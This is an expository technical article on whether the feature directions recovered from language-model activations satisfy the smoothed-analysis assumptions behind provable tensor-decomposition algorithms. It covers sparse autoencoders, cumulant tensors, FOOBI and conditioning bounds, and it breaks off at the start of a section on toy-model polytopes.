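# Do the feature dictionaries of language models satisfy the assumptions of smoothed analysis?

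## What does it mean for a feature dictionary to be generic, smoothed or worst-case?

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in a neural network's internal space, one for each property of the input that the network represents. To learn what a language model computes, researchers try to recover this list from recordings of the model's internal activity. Some algorithms from theoretical computer science provably recover such lists, even when they contain more directions than the space has dimensions. Many of these guarantees depend on the smoothed-analysis assumption that small random displacements have moved the directions away from any worst-case position. The directions that researchers find in trained networks often form regular patterns (opposite pairs, polygons, circles, clusters), so it is far from obvious that they meet this assumption.

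### Features as directions

At each position in a text, each layer of a language model produces a list of n numbers, the activation vector x, where n commonly runs to thousands. According to the linear representation hypothesis, x is roughly a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = Az + noise = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + noise.

The vectors a₁ to aₘ are the feature directions, here scaled to length one. The dictionary A is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, and the code z lists how strongly each feature is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of features. Few features apply to any one passage, so most entries of z are zero.

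A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more columns than the space has dimensions (m > n). Superposition loosely means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in 2022 in toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data with known features. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every feature to within a stated tolerance.

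An example with three features in two dimensions shows how overlap between directions can cause decoding errors. The directions are 120° apart: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is x = (2, 0), and its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero, an operation known as ReLU, gives the correct code, (2, 0, 0). If the strengths are instead (2, 1, 0), the activation is (1.5, 0.87) and the inner products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The same decoder then returns (1.5, 0, 0), which misses the second feature. If all three features are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and x = 0. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which no features are present.

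The Gram matrix G records these overlaps. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of aᵢ and aⱼ, so in the example it has ones on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest off-diagonal entry in absolute value, which is 0.5 here. The coherence of an overcomplete dictionary is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), known as the Welch bound, and the three directions in the example meet this bound exactly. The bound is low in high dimensions. For 16,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.03, which is why a wide layer could in principle hold far more features than dimensions with little interference between any two of them. But interference adds up, so if s features are active with strengths of at most one, the inner-product readings can be off by up to about s times the coherence.

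### What a sparse autoencoder estimates

In a real language model nobody knows A or z. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that estimates both from a large sample of activations. In its basic form it computes

ẑ = ReLU(Ex + b) and then x̂ = Dẑ + c.

The encoder E turns an activation into an estimated code ẑ, and the decoder D turns the code back into an estimated activation x̂. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while a penalty keeps ẑ sparse. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries of ẑ. The columns of D are the learned dictionary.

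This procedure mixes two mathematical tasks, and a third usually follows it. Decoding means finding z when A is known. This can be hard on its own. In the three-direction example, the codes (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) all produce the same x because a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0. The first is the sparsest if strengths cannot be negative, but all three are equally sparse if negative strengths are allowed. Shi and colleagues cite the classical theorem of compressed sensing, which says that sparse optimization recovers every code with s active entries from about s·log(m/s) dimensions if all small groups of columns are close to orthogonal.

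Dictionary learning means finding A itself from samples of x. The aim is for A to be identifiable, meaning that the data determine it up to the order, scale and sign of its columns. Good reconstruction is no evidence of this, because a decoder whose columns are the n coordinate axes and their negatives can reconstruct every activation perfectly with non-negative codes, whatever A is. Only a sparsity requirement, together with assumptions about how the codes vary, can favour the true directions over these axes.

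Interpreting a direction means saying what it stands for and whether the network uses it. This requires looking at the texts on which the feature is active, or changing its strength and observing the output. For this reason, Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale that places recovering a direction and demonstrating its causal role on different levels. The smoothed guarantees concern dictionary learning and do not establish whether a recovered direction should be labeled "French".

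We therefore need to distinguish two dictionaries. The network's dictionary A consists of the directions the network uses, if the linear model describes it at all. The SAE's dictionary D is an estimate of A that also depends on the SAE's size, penalty and random starting point. In toy models, researchers can read A directly from the weights, so the triangles and pentagons that Elhage and colleagues reported are properties of A. Most geometric findings on language models come from D. For example, if two columns of D are nearly parallel, the network may have two similar features, or the SAE may have split one feature into two.

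The gap could be wide. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random initialization scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Such a dictionary would look random to any test of its geometry, but the result would be almost no evidence about A, and the guarantees need their assumptions to hold for A.

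### Three ways to judge an algorithm

The idea of a smoothed input comes from a puzzle about the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947 to maximize a linear quantity under linear constraints. The method moves from corner to corner of the region the constraints allow. It is fast in practice, but for almost every deterministic rule for choosing the next corner, mathematicians have constructed problems that take it exponentially many steps.

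Worst-case analysis measures an algorithm by its performance on the most difficult input of a given size, and the simplex method performs poorly by that standard. Random-instance analysis, usually called average-case analysis, draws the input from a probability distribution and measures the expected running time. By the early 1980s, several researchers had shown that the simplex method performs well by this standard for various distributions. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, did not find this a convincing explanation of the method's speed in practice, since the problems people actually solve may look nothing like random ones. A large matrix of independent random numbers has special properties that one can predict almost exactly.

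Their alternative, first presented in 2001, lets an adversary choose the input and then shakes it a little. If C(x) is the cost of running the algorithm on input x, the smoothed cost is

max over x of E[C(x + σ‖x‖g)],

where g is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers, E is the average over g, and σ sets the strength of the shaking. As σ goes to zero the formula gives the worst case. When σ is so large that the noise swamps x, it gives the average case. For intermediate σ an algorithm scores well only if bad inputs are rare in every small neighbourhood, including the neighbourhoods of the worst inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has a smoothed cost polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ.

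We might expect such results because bad inputs may be isolated and fragile. *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the word "isolated" for the bad cases that suit the method. In an interview for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman described bad inputs as points near some low-dimensional surface, and passed on Teng's image that nobody could build one with boxing gloves on. The perturbation cannot be too small, however. Spielman and Teng note that the known bad examples for the simplex method survive exponentially small perturbations, so a guarantee that held at every σ, however tiny, would be close to a worst-case guarantee.

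For dictionaries the recipe changes in one respect. Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, sets it out for the hidden vectors of a statistical model, a role that the feature directions play here:

1. An adversary chooses the vectors, as awkwardly as it likes.
2. Each vector receives an independent Gaussian displacement with variance ρ²/n in every coordinate, so that its typical length is ρ.
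3. The algorithm receives data generated from the displaced vectors, with a small further error that may again be adversarial.
4. It has to recover the displaced vectors approximately.

The size ρ may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

So the random perturbation is applied to A, and it affects the samples of x through A. Bhaskara and colleagues observe that in many such problems, perturbing the samples cannot reproduce the effect of perturbing the parameters. Adding noise to recorded activations before training an SAE therefore cannot provide the guarantee, because it would make the data noisier without changing the feature directions.

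The usual justification for smoothing is also weaker for feature directions. Spielman and Teng had in mind inputs that come from measurements, with errors in the last digits, whereas feature directions come from training. The initial weights and the order of the data are random, but training then moves the directions towards arrangements that lower the loss, and this may undo random displacements. The regular polygons in toy models suggest that it sometimes does. The claim that a trained network's final directions are randomly perturbed is therefore a hypothesis.

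### Generic, well-conditioned, structured, hard

Discussions of whether feature directions "look random" tend to run together four properties that can occur separately.

Generic position is a yes-or-no property. A dictionary has it if its vectors avoid every algebraic coincidence, such as two vectors at an exact right angle, or three in one plane when the space has three or more dimensions. The dictionaries with a given coincidence have measure zero, so a random draw from any continuous distribution has probability zero of producing one. A theorem about generic dictionaries covers every dictionary that avoids all such coincidences, even if it misses one by only a billionth.

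Conditioning measures how close a set of vectors is to linear dependence. If the vectors are the columns of a matrix, its smallest singular value is the length of the shortest vector one can make by combining them with coefficients whose squares add up to one. It is zero exactly when the vectors are linearly dependent. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, so it is at least 1 and grows without limit near dependence. Spielman and Teng's short survey *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, which shares its title with their longer paper, gives a simple argument for square matrices that links random perturbation to conditioning. If all the columns but one are held fixed, they span a flat subspace, and the remaining column's random displacement has a Gaussian component at right angles to it. The column therefore rarely lands close to the subspace, wherever the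 adversary put it. Adding up the probabilities of failure for each column bounds the probability that any column lands too close to the span of the others. A sharper version of the result implies that if Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 is added to each entry of any 100-by-100 matrix, the smallest singular value falls below about 1/180,000 with a probability of at most one percent.

The columns of an overcomplete dictionary are always linearly dependent, so the relevant conditioning is that of small groups of columns for decoding, and of products such as a⊗a for the dictionary learning theorems. The product a⊗a is the table of all pairwise products of the entries of a vector a. These products belong to a larger space, which can contain more linearly independent vectors.

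Structure is any regularity an observer can see in G, such as repeated angles, blocks, clusters or a tree. A family of problems is computationally hard if no efficient algorithm solves all of them. A single dictionary cannot be hard in this sense, because a trivial program could print it. Vijayaraghavan notes that the general problem behind recovering overcomplete dictionaries from moments of the data is NP-hard, but this does not settle how hard any particular subfamily is. If a dictionary violates a theorem's condition, that theorem's guarantee does not cover it, but another algorithm may still recover it.

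An orthonormal basis, a set of n unit vectors all at right angles, shows that a highly structured dictionary can still be easy to recover. It is not generic, because almost any small perturbation would destroy the right angles. But Vijayaraghavan's basic recovery theorem requires linear independence, and it tolerates the most error, other things equal, when the condition number is smallest. An orthonormal basis is linearly independent and has a condition number of 1, the smallest possible.

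Two nearly parallel vectors show the reverse. Let a₁ = (1, 0) and let a₂ be a unit vector at an angle of 0.001 radians to it. The two are linearly independent, and a slight adjustment of the angle would remove any other coincidence, so a theorem about generic vectors covers them. Their condition number, however, is about 2,000. Suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 1, so x = (1, 0), and noise changes the activation to (1, 0.001). The result is within a millionth of a₂, so an error of one part in a thousand has changed the code from (1, 0) to almost exactly (0, 1). The pair has no obvious pattern and poses no computational difficulty, but recovering the right code requires very precise data.

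The same pair shows how to estimate ρ from an arrangement. If an adversary had made the two vectors identical, independent displacements of size ρ would have left them about 1.4ρ apart, so a gap of 0.001 would correspond to a ρ of about 0.0007. Smoothing describes how an arrangement was produced, so no single matrix is "smoothed" in itself, and a trained network provides only one arrangement, with no record of an adversary. We can still check whether that arrangement has the properties that perturbed arrangements almost always have, above all a smallest singular value that exceeds zero by a margin depending on ρ.

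For a real network's dictionary A, we need to know whether there is a perturbation size ρ for which A is as well conditioned as the theorems show a randomly perturbed dictionary to be, and whether that ρ is large enough to be useful. In theory, "large enough" means at least a fixed power of 1/n. This doesn't give an exact threshold for a single model, which has only one value of n, so in practice ρ is large enough if someone could feasibly obtain the data and precision that the guarantee requires at that ρ.

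## What do smoothed guarantees promise, and on what conditions?

The smoothed guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries concern tensors, which are tables of numbers with one or more indices. The number of indices is the tensor's order, so a matrix has order two. An algorithm first condenses the recorded activations into a tensor of order four or five, then splits that tensor into one term per feature direction. The random perturbation matters for the splitting because it keeps the terms away from linear dependence.

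### From activations to a tensor

Averages of pairwise products do not determine the dictionary. If the entries of z are independent, the covariance matrix of x is Σⱼ Var(zⱼ)aⱼaⱼᵀ plus the covariance of the noise, and many different dictionaries produce the same matrix. Statisticians call this the rotation problem, which *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2013) traces back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. Tensors of order three and above typically have only one decomposition with the fewest possible terms, so higher-order averages can identify the dictionary.

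The useful averages are cumulants. The second cumulant of a random variable is its variance, and the fourth cumulant of a variable with mean zero is κ₄(z) = E[z⁴] − 3E[z²]². As with variance, the fourth cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their fourth cumulants. Multiplying a variable by c multiplies its fourth cumulant by c⁴. The fourth cumulant of a Gaussian variable is zero.

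Now take any fixed vector u and measure the activation along it. Since u·x = Σⱼ (u·aⱼ)zⱼ + u·noise, independent codes and independent Gaussian noise give

κ₄(u·x) = Σⱼ κ₄(zⱼ)(u·aⱼ)⁴.

The number (u·aⱼ)⁴ is the inner product of u⊗u⊗u⊗u with aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ. Because the equation holds for every u, the full table of fourth cumulants of x must be

K₄ = Σⱼ κ₄(zⱼ) aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ.

Anyone can estimate K₄ from samples of x without knowing A or z. The same argument with fifth cumulants gives a weighted sum of fivefold products.

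The weights depend on how often a feature occurs. If a feature is present with probability p, always at strength 1, then κ₄ = p(1 − p)(1 − 6p + 6p²), which is about p when p is small. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens therefore has a weight of about one millionth. At p ≈ 0.21 the weight is zero, so the feature does not appear in K₄. If the codes are not independent, the sum also includes terms that mix several directions, such as aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ, so it no longer has one term per feature.

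A finite sample gives only an estimate of the tensor K₄. Vijayaraghavan notes that estimating even a single number to accuracy ε typically takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, so an algorithm that works only on the exact tensor cannot be used to learn from data.

### Splitting the tensor

The basic algorithm is simultaneous diagonalization, which Harshman published in 1970 and credited to Jennrich. It works on order-three tensors, T = Σᵢ uᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗wᵢ, when the uᵢ are linearly independent, the vᵢ are linearly independent, and no two wᵢ are parallel. Although the directions in an overcomplete dictionary are always linearly dependent, their tensor products can be linearly independent.

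To use this, we flatten a higher-order tensor. An order-5 tensor has five indices, each running from 1 to n. If we treat the first two as one index with n² values, and the next two as another, we get an n² × n² × n tensor with the same entries. Each term a⊗a⊗a⊗a⊗a becomes (a⊗a)⊗(a⊗a)⊗a. The matrix with columns aᵢ⊗aᵢ is the Khatri-Rao product of A with itself, written A⊙A. It has n² rows and m columns, so its columns can be linearly independent even when m is far larger than n.

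Write B for A⊙A. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Draw two random vectors g and h. Add up the n slices of the table along its last index, weighting each slice by the corresponding entry of g. This gives an n² × n² matrix M_g = B D_g Bᵀ, where D_g is diagonal and its i-th entry is g·aᵢ times the weight of feature i. Do the same with h to obtain M_h = B D_h Bᵀ.
2. Multiply M_g by the pseudoinverse of M_h, which plays the part of an inverse for a matrix that has none. If the columns of B are independent, the result is B D_g D_h⁻¹ B⁺, where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B.
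3. Compute the eigenvectors of this matrix with non-zero eigenvalues. Column i of B is one of them, with eigenvalue (g·aᵢ)/(h·aᵢ). Random g and h make these ratios all different unless two directions are parallel, so each eigenvector is one of the products aᵢ⊗aᵢ, up to scale.
4. Write each eigenvector as an n × n matrix. It is a multiple of aᵢaᵢᵀ, from which one can read off aᵢ up to sign.

If the tensor is exact, linear independence of the columns of B is enough for recovery. If the tensor has errors and the columns of B are nearly dependent, the eigenvectors can be far from the true ones. Bhaskara and colleagues (2013) show that the algorithm recovers each term to within ε if no entry of the error tensor exceeds ε times a polynomial in 1/κ, 1/n and 1/δ, where κ is a bound on the condition number of B and δ is the smallest distance between two of the directions.

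### The squared-Gram test

We can find out how close B is to linear dependence without writing down its n² rows. The inner product of two of its columns is

⟨aᵢ⊗aᵢ, aⱼ⊗aⱼ⟩ = Σₚ Σ_q aᵢ(p)aᵢ(q)aⱼ(p)aⱼ(q) = (aᵢ·aⱼ)².

The Gram matrix of B is therefore G with each entry squared. The squared-Gram test computes the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix. When m is at most n², the square root of that eigenvalue is the smallest singular value of B. If the eigenvalue is zero, the products are linearly dependent and simultaneous diagonalization of the order-5 tensor fails. For the three directions at 120° from the previous section, this matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, all well above zero, so the directions pass the test even though they add up to zero.

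Other dictionaries fail for less visible reasons. Vijayaraghavan sets a counterexample as an exercise, with a hint to use two orthonormal bases. The products eᵢeᵢᵀ for any orthonormal basis add up to the identity, so subtracting the sum for one basis from the sum for the other gives zero. In 768 dimensions, one can combine the coordinate axes with the scaled columns of a Hadamard matrix, which has orthogonal columns and entries that are all 1 or −1. No two of these 1,536 directions have a cosine above 0.037 in absolute value, yet the test gives exactly zero, so low coherence does not guarantee that a dictionary passes.

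Each product a⊗a is symmetric, so it lies in a space of n(n + 1)/2 dimensions. For GPT-2 small, a small language model with activation width n = 768, that is 295,296 dimensions. A dictionary with more directions than that always scores zero on the test. For comparison, 24,576 uniformly random directions, 32 times the activation width, would score roughly 0.5, and the condition number of B would be roughly 8. These estimates treat the products as unstructured random vectors.

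### The theorems of 2013

The smoothed theorems also cover an adversary who starts from two orthonormal bases. The main technical result of Bhaskara and colleagues (2013) concerns the Kruskal rank, the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. The τ-robust Kruskal rank is the largest k for which every set of k columns has a smallest singular value of at least 1/τ. In the worst case, the Kruskal rank of a Khatri-Rao product U⊙V is only about the sum of the Kruskal ranks of U and V, which would limit the order-5 method to about 2n components. After perturbation, the robust ranks multiply instead. If U and V have at most n²/2 columns each, then with high probability the columns of the perturbed product are linearly independent, with a smallest singular value of at least a fixed power of ρ/n.

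Applied to a tensor of order ℓ, this yields their theorem on recovery:

- The number of components can be as large as n^⌊(ℓ−1)/2⌋/2, where the brackets mean rounding down.
- If every entry of the error tensor is at most ε(ρ/n)^(3^ℓ), with ε below 1, the algorithm recovers every term to within ε.
- It succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−Cn^(1/3^ℓ)), for some constant C, in time n^(C·3^ℓ).

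The proof uses the leave-one-out distance, which is the shortest distance from any column to the span of the others. For a matrix with m columns, the smallest singular value lies between this distance divided by √m and the distance itself. The rest follows the pattern of Spielman and Teng's argument for square matrices, except that their free column has an independent random number in every coordinate, while the free column here is a product x̃⊗ỹ of two perturbed vectors, whose n² entries depend on only 2n random numbers.

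The argument still works because there are at most n²/2 columns in all, so the space orthogonal to the fixed columns has at least n²/2 dimensions. Bhaskara and colleagues construct on the order of √n matrices Mᵢ in that space for which the numbers x̃ᵀMᵢỹ are sufficiently independent. Any one of these numbers may be tiny, but the chance that all of them are tiny falls exponentially with their count.

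They worked for this exponential bound because nobody can repeat the perturbation. The algorithm can redraw g and h if the first draw is unlucky, but a trained network has only one dictionary, even if it is a bad one. A shorter proof, using a standard inequality for polynomials of Gaussian variables, would typically show that the smallest singular value exceeds γ with probability 1 − √γ. For a failure probability of one in a million, γ would have to be 10⁻¹², and the data would have to be correspondingly precise. As Bhaskara and colleagues point out in the 2018 decoupling paper, an algorithm whose running time grows like 1/γ could then exceed time T with probability 1/√T, which is too often for the average running time to be polynomial.

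### Numbers for 768 dimensions

For n = 768 and an order-5 tensor, the 2013 theorem allows 768²/2 = 294,912 components, or 384 times the dimension, but it tolerates very little error. With ρ = 0.1, ρ/n is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, and raising it to the power 3⁵ = 243 gives about 10⁻⁹⁴⁴. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻³²⁴. By the 1/ε² rule, this precision would require about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ samples. The bound on the failure probability is also weak at this size. Because 768^(1/243) is only 1.03, the theorem would allow a failure probability of 36 percent if C were 1.

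These figures reflect how the proof works, and dictionaries may behave far better. The exponent 3^ℓ comes from an induction over the ℓ factors of the product. The printed theorem sets ℓ to 5, the order of the whole tensor, although each flattened block has only two factors. For two factors, the paper's general bound has the exponent 3² = 9, which gives a smallest singular value of at least about 10⁻³⁵. Its separate theorem on pairs gives a still better margin, ρ² divided by an unspecified power of n, with a failure probability of exp(−√n), about 10⁻¹² here.

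Vijayaraghavan presents a sharper result, based on work by Anari and colleagues in 2018. For ℓ factors and at most (1 − δ)n^ℓ columns, the smallest singular value is at least a constant times (ρ/n)^ℓ, except with probability at most m·exp(−cδn). For pairs at ρ = 0.1, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times the constant. The sharper bound raises the error that the recovery theorem tolerates from ε(ρ/n)^(3^ℓ) to ε(ρ/n)^(O(ℓ)), so the exponent grows only in proportion to ℓ.

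### The same vector in every mode

All these theorems assume that the modes of the tensor (its index positions) are perturbed independently, which is not true of a dictionary. In the smoothed model of 2013, each mode has its own vectors and its own perturbations, so a typical product is x̃⊗ỹ, with independent randomness in x̃ and ỹ. In the cumulant tensor of a dictionary, the same vector occupies every mode, so the product is x̃⊗x̃, which is built from only n random numbers.

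One workaround splits the coordinates into two halves, whose displacements are independent, and keeps only the products of a coordinate from one half and a coordinate from the other. For n = 768, this leaves 384² = 147,456 products, so the method can handle at most that many directions. The decoupling paper avoids this loss.

The idea is easiest to see for pairs. Let M be a symmetric matrix and let q(v) = vᵀMv. Split the random displacement of x into two independent Gaussian parts, and write x̃ = y + z, where z is one part and y is x plus the other. Since z and −z have the same distribution, so do y + z and y − z. If q(y + z) and q(y − z) are both tiny, their difference, 4yᵀMz, is tiny too, and y and z are independent. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the probability that both values are tiny is at least the square of the probability that one of them is. So the probability of a tiny value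 when the same vector is used twice is at most the square root of the probability when two independent vectors are used. If the second probability is exponentially small, the first is too.

With this tool, Bhaskara and colleagues prove that the smallest singular value of A⊙A is at least a constant times (ρ/n)²/√m when the number of directions, m, is at most (1 − δ)n(n + 1)/2. This limit is close to the largest number for which independence is possible. The failure probability is at most m·exp(−cδn). For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions with ρ = 0.1, the bound on the singular value is about 10⁻¹⁰ times the constant. The bound on the failure probability weakens as m approaches n(n + 1)/2, because δ goes to zero. With 294,912 directions, δ is 0.0013 and δn is only about 1.

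The bound of 10⁻¹⁰ may be too pessimistic. If an adversary makes two directions identical, perturbations of size ρ = 0.1 still leave a smallest singular value of about 0.14. If the adversary puts all 24,576 directions at a single point, the smallest singular value falls to roughly ρ² = 0.01, because the displacements span only 768 dimensions and most of the independence has to come from products of displacements, which have size ρ². A factor of ρ² is therefore unavoidable, but much of the factor 1/n² may be an artefact of the proof. Vijayaraghavan notes that the right power of n is unknown. *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* (Bhaskara, 2024) simplifies several existing proofs of this kind and extends them to further families of matrices.

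### Methods that need only order four

In 768 dimensions, a fifth-order tensor has about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ entries and a fourth-order tensor has about 3.5 × 10¹¹, so it would help to use only K₄. The FOOBI algorithm (fourth-order-only blind identification) does this. Cardoso introduced the approach in 1991, and De Lathauwer and colleagues developed it in 2007. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) divides the algorithm into three steps: find the span of the products aᵢ⊗aᵢ, find the products within that span, and read off each aᵢ.

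To find the span, the algorithm flattens K₄ into an n² × n² matrix and takes its column space. Every matrix in this span has the form Σᵢ cᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ, and the algorithm looks for those of rank one. A non-zero matrix has rank one exactly when all its 2 × 2 minors, the determinants formed from two rows and two columns, are zero. When we expand the minors of Σᵢ cᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ, the terms with cᵢ² drop out because each aᵢaᵢᵀ has rank one. This leaves one term for each pair of directions, with coefficient cᵢcⱼ. If these pair terms are linearly independent, the minors are all zero only when every cᵢcⱼ is zero, so only one cᵢ is non-zero. The only rank-one matrices in the span are then multiples of the aᵢaᵢᵀ.

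FOOBI therefore has a second condition that the squared-Gram test does not check. The three directions at 120° score 0.75 on the test but fail this condition, because there are three pairs of directions and a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has only one minor. Any method that uses only fourth cumulants also fails on this example if the three features have equal weights. K₄ then stays the same when all three directions rotate together, so it cannot determine their orientation, although fifth cumulants can.

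The 2007 paper claimed that FOOBI succeeds on generic tensors with up to n(n + 1)/2 components. *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace* (Dastidar, Weicht and Wein, 2025) reports that Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan found an error in the proof in 2023 and established the weaker limit (n − 1)²/4. The 2025 paper raises this limit to (n − 2)²/2, which is 293,378 for n = 768, but it assumes an exact tensor and generic vectors that differ from mode to mode. For a dictionary, the pair terms lie in a space of n²(n² − 1)/12 dimensions, so they are always linearly dependent above about 240,800 directions.

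The first robust analysis at order four is by Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*. They recast FOOBI as a sequence of convex optimization problems, known as sum-of-squares relaxations, and prove that the relative error in each recovered direction is at most a constant times

(‖E‖/λ) · κ.

Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the flattened error tensor, and κ is a polynomial in the condition numbers of A⊙A and of a matrix of pair terms. λ is the result of the squared-Gram test on directions whose lengths include the weights κ₄(zⱼ). It is at most the weight of the rarest feature, so rare features make the whole recovery more sensitive to error. For smoothed vectors, Ma and colleagues show that κ is at most polynomial with probability exponentially close to one, for up to n²/10 components, or 58,982 in 768 dimensions.

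In 2018 Bhaskara and colleagues analysed FOOBI. This is difficult because the algorithm sets up its equations from the eigenvectors of the flattened tensor, and small errors can change those eigenvectors completely when their eigenvalues are close together. They prove that the solution stays close to the true one even when the equations change greatly, and they extend the method to tensors of order 2ℓ with up to cnˡ components, for a constant c that depends on ℓ. *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (2022), by Hopkins, Schramm and Shi, reduces the running time to about m²n³, up to logarithmic factors. For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions this is some 3 × 10¹⁷ operations before constants, which is feasible, and the precision of the tensor is a greater obstacle than the amount of computation.

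| Result | Tensor order | Directions allowed for n = 768 | Same vector in every mode | Tolerates error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara and colleagues, 2013 | 5 | 294,912 | no | yes |
| Bhaskara and colleagues, 2018, with simultaneous diagonalization | 5 | (1 − δ) × 295,296 | yes | yes |
| Ma and colleagues | 4 | 58,982 | yes | yes |
| Bhaskara and colleagues, 2018, with FOOBI | 4 | c × 589,824, c unspecified | yes | yes |
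| Dastidar and colleagues | 4 | 293,378 | no | no |

For tensors of order three, where estimation is easiest, the smoothed guarantees cover no more components than the dimension, n. *Undercomplete Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors in Linear Time* (Koiran and Saha, 2024) gives a smoothed analysis for at most n components. In 2020, Vijayaraghavan knew of no smoothed polynomial-time algorithm for even slightly more than n. Dastidar and colleagues report that the best method for generic tensors of order three handles nearly 2n.

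### A checklist

To apply one of these theorems to the dictionary of a trained network, we would have to establish six things:

1. **Independent perturbations.** Each direction contains a random displacement of its own, independent of the others and no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. The Gaussian shape is a convenience, and many of the results hold for other distributions that spread their probability widely enough. If this condition is in doubt, one can test the conditioning of the given dictionary directly, since the algorithms depend on the perturbation only through that. The squared-Gram test is sufficient for this at order five if no two directions are nearly parallel; order four also requires the pair terms.

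2. **Component count.** The number of features is below the limit for the chosen method. All features with a non-negligible weight count, including those too rare for an SAE to pick up.

3. **Independent codes.** The strengths of different features are statistically independent, their fourth or fifth cumulants are not zero, and the noise is independent of them and Gaussian. Without this the tensor is not a weighted sum with one term per direction, however well placed the directions are.

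4. **Small error.** Everything in the measured tensor that the model does not explain stays within the tolerance of the theorem, which for smoothed dictionaries is a power of ρ/n. Vijayaraghavan notes that sum-of-squares methods can tolerate a constant amount of error in some settings, but mostly when the directions are fully random or have low coherence.

5. **Enough samples.** Sampling error counts towards the same tolerance. At a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, the 1/ε² rule gives about 10²⁰ activation vectors. A dictionary with much better conditioning than the theorems guarantee would need far fewer, although rare features push the number up again.

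6. **Use of the analysed algorithm.** The guarantees belong to simultaneous diagonalization, FOOBI and their relatives, applied to a cumulant tensor. SAE training never computes such a tensor. If a network met the other five conditions, its activations would determine the dictionary and a known algorithm could find it, but the columns of a trained SAE could still be wrong.

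## Do antipodal pairs and polytopes break those conditions?

Of the shapes found in toy models, antipodal pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms fail the squared-Gram test with a score of exactly zero, while triangles and tetrahedra pass comfortably. A small random displacement would make the three failing shapes pass, but training on the toy task tends to undo such displacements. It is much less certain that these shapes exist in large networks.

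### The toy model

The evidence for the shapes starts with Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated artificial codes z in which each entry is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. Their model compresses z to x = Az, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, and then estimates the code as

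ẑ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b).

The same matrix A encodes and decodes. Training adjusts A and b to minimize the squared error in each feature, weighted by an importance that the experimenter sets. The columns of A can have any length, and a feature that the model drops has a column of length near zero.

Without the ReLU, the model keeps only the most important features, one per dimension, at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the number it keeps depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features of different importance in two dimensions. On dense data, the model represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs, in which one direction is the negative of the other. At 90 percent, all five formed a pentagon.

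To look for shapes that nobody can draw, they trained models with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and computed a fractional dimension for each feature:

Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (âᵢ·aⱼ)²,

where âᵢ is aᵢ scaled to length one. The denominator adds up how strongly all the features, including feature i itself, point along direction i. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors the squared cosines are 1, 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655. They add up to 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension. A feature at right angles to all others has a whole one.

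As sparsity varied, the fractional dimensions clustered at 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an antipodal pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism). A square antiprism has eight corners on two parallel squares, one twisted by 45 degrees against the other. The shapes lay in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in different shapes did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues compare the shapes to solutions of the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere.

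They also doubted how far the finding would generalize. The structure seemed "too elegant to be true", and they thought it was probably due in part to the toy model. In two-dimensional models, gradient descent often stopped at worse solutions, so to get clean shapes they had to train each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

### Why a ReLU favours opposite directions

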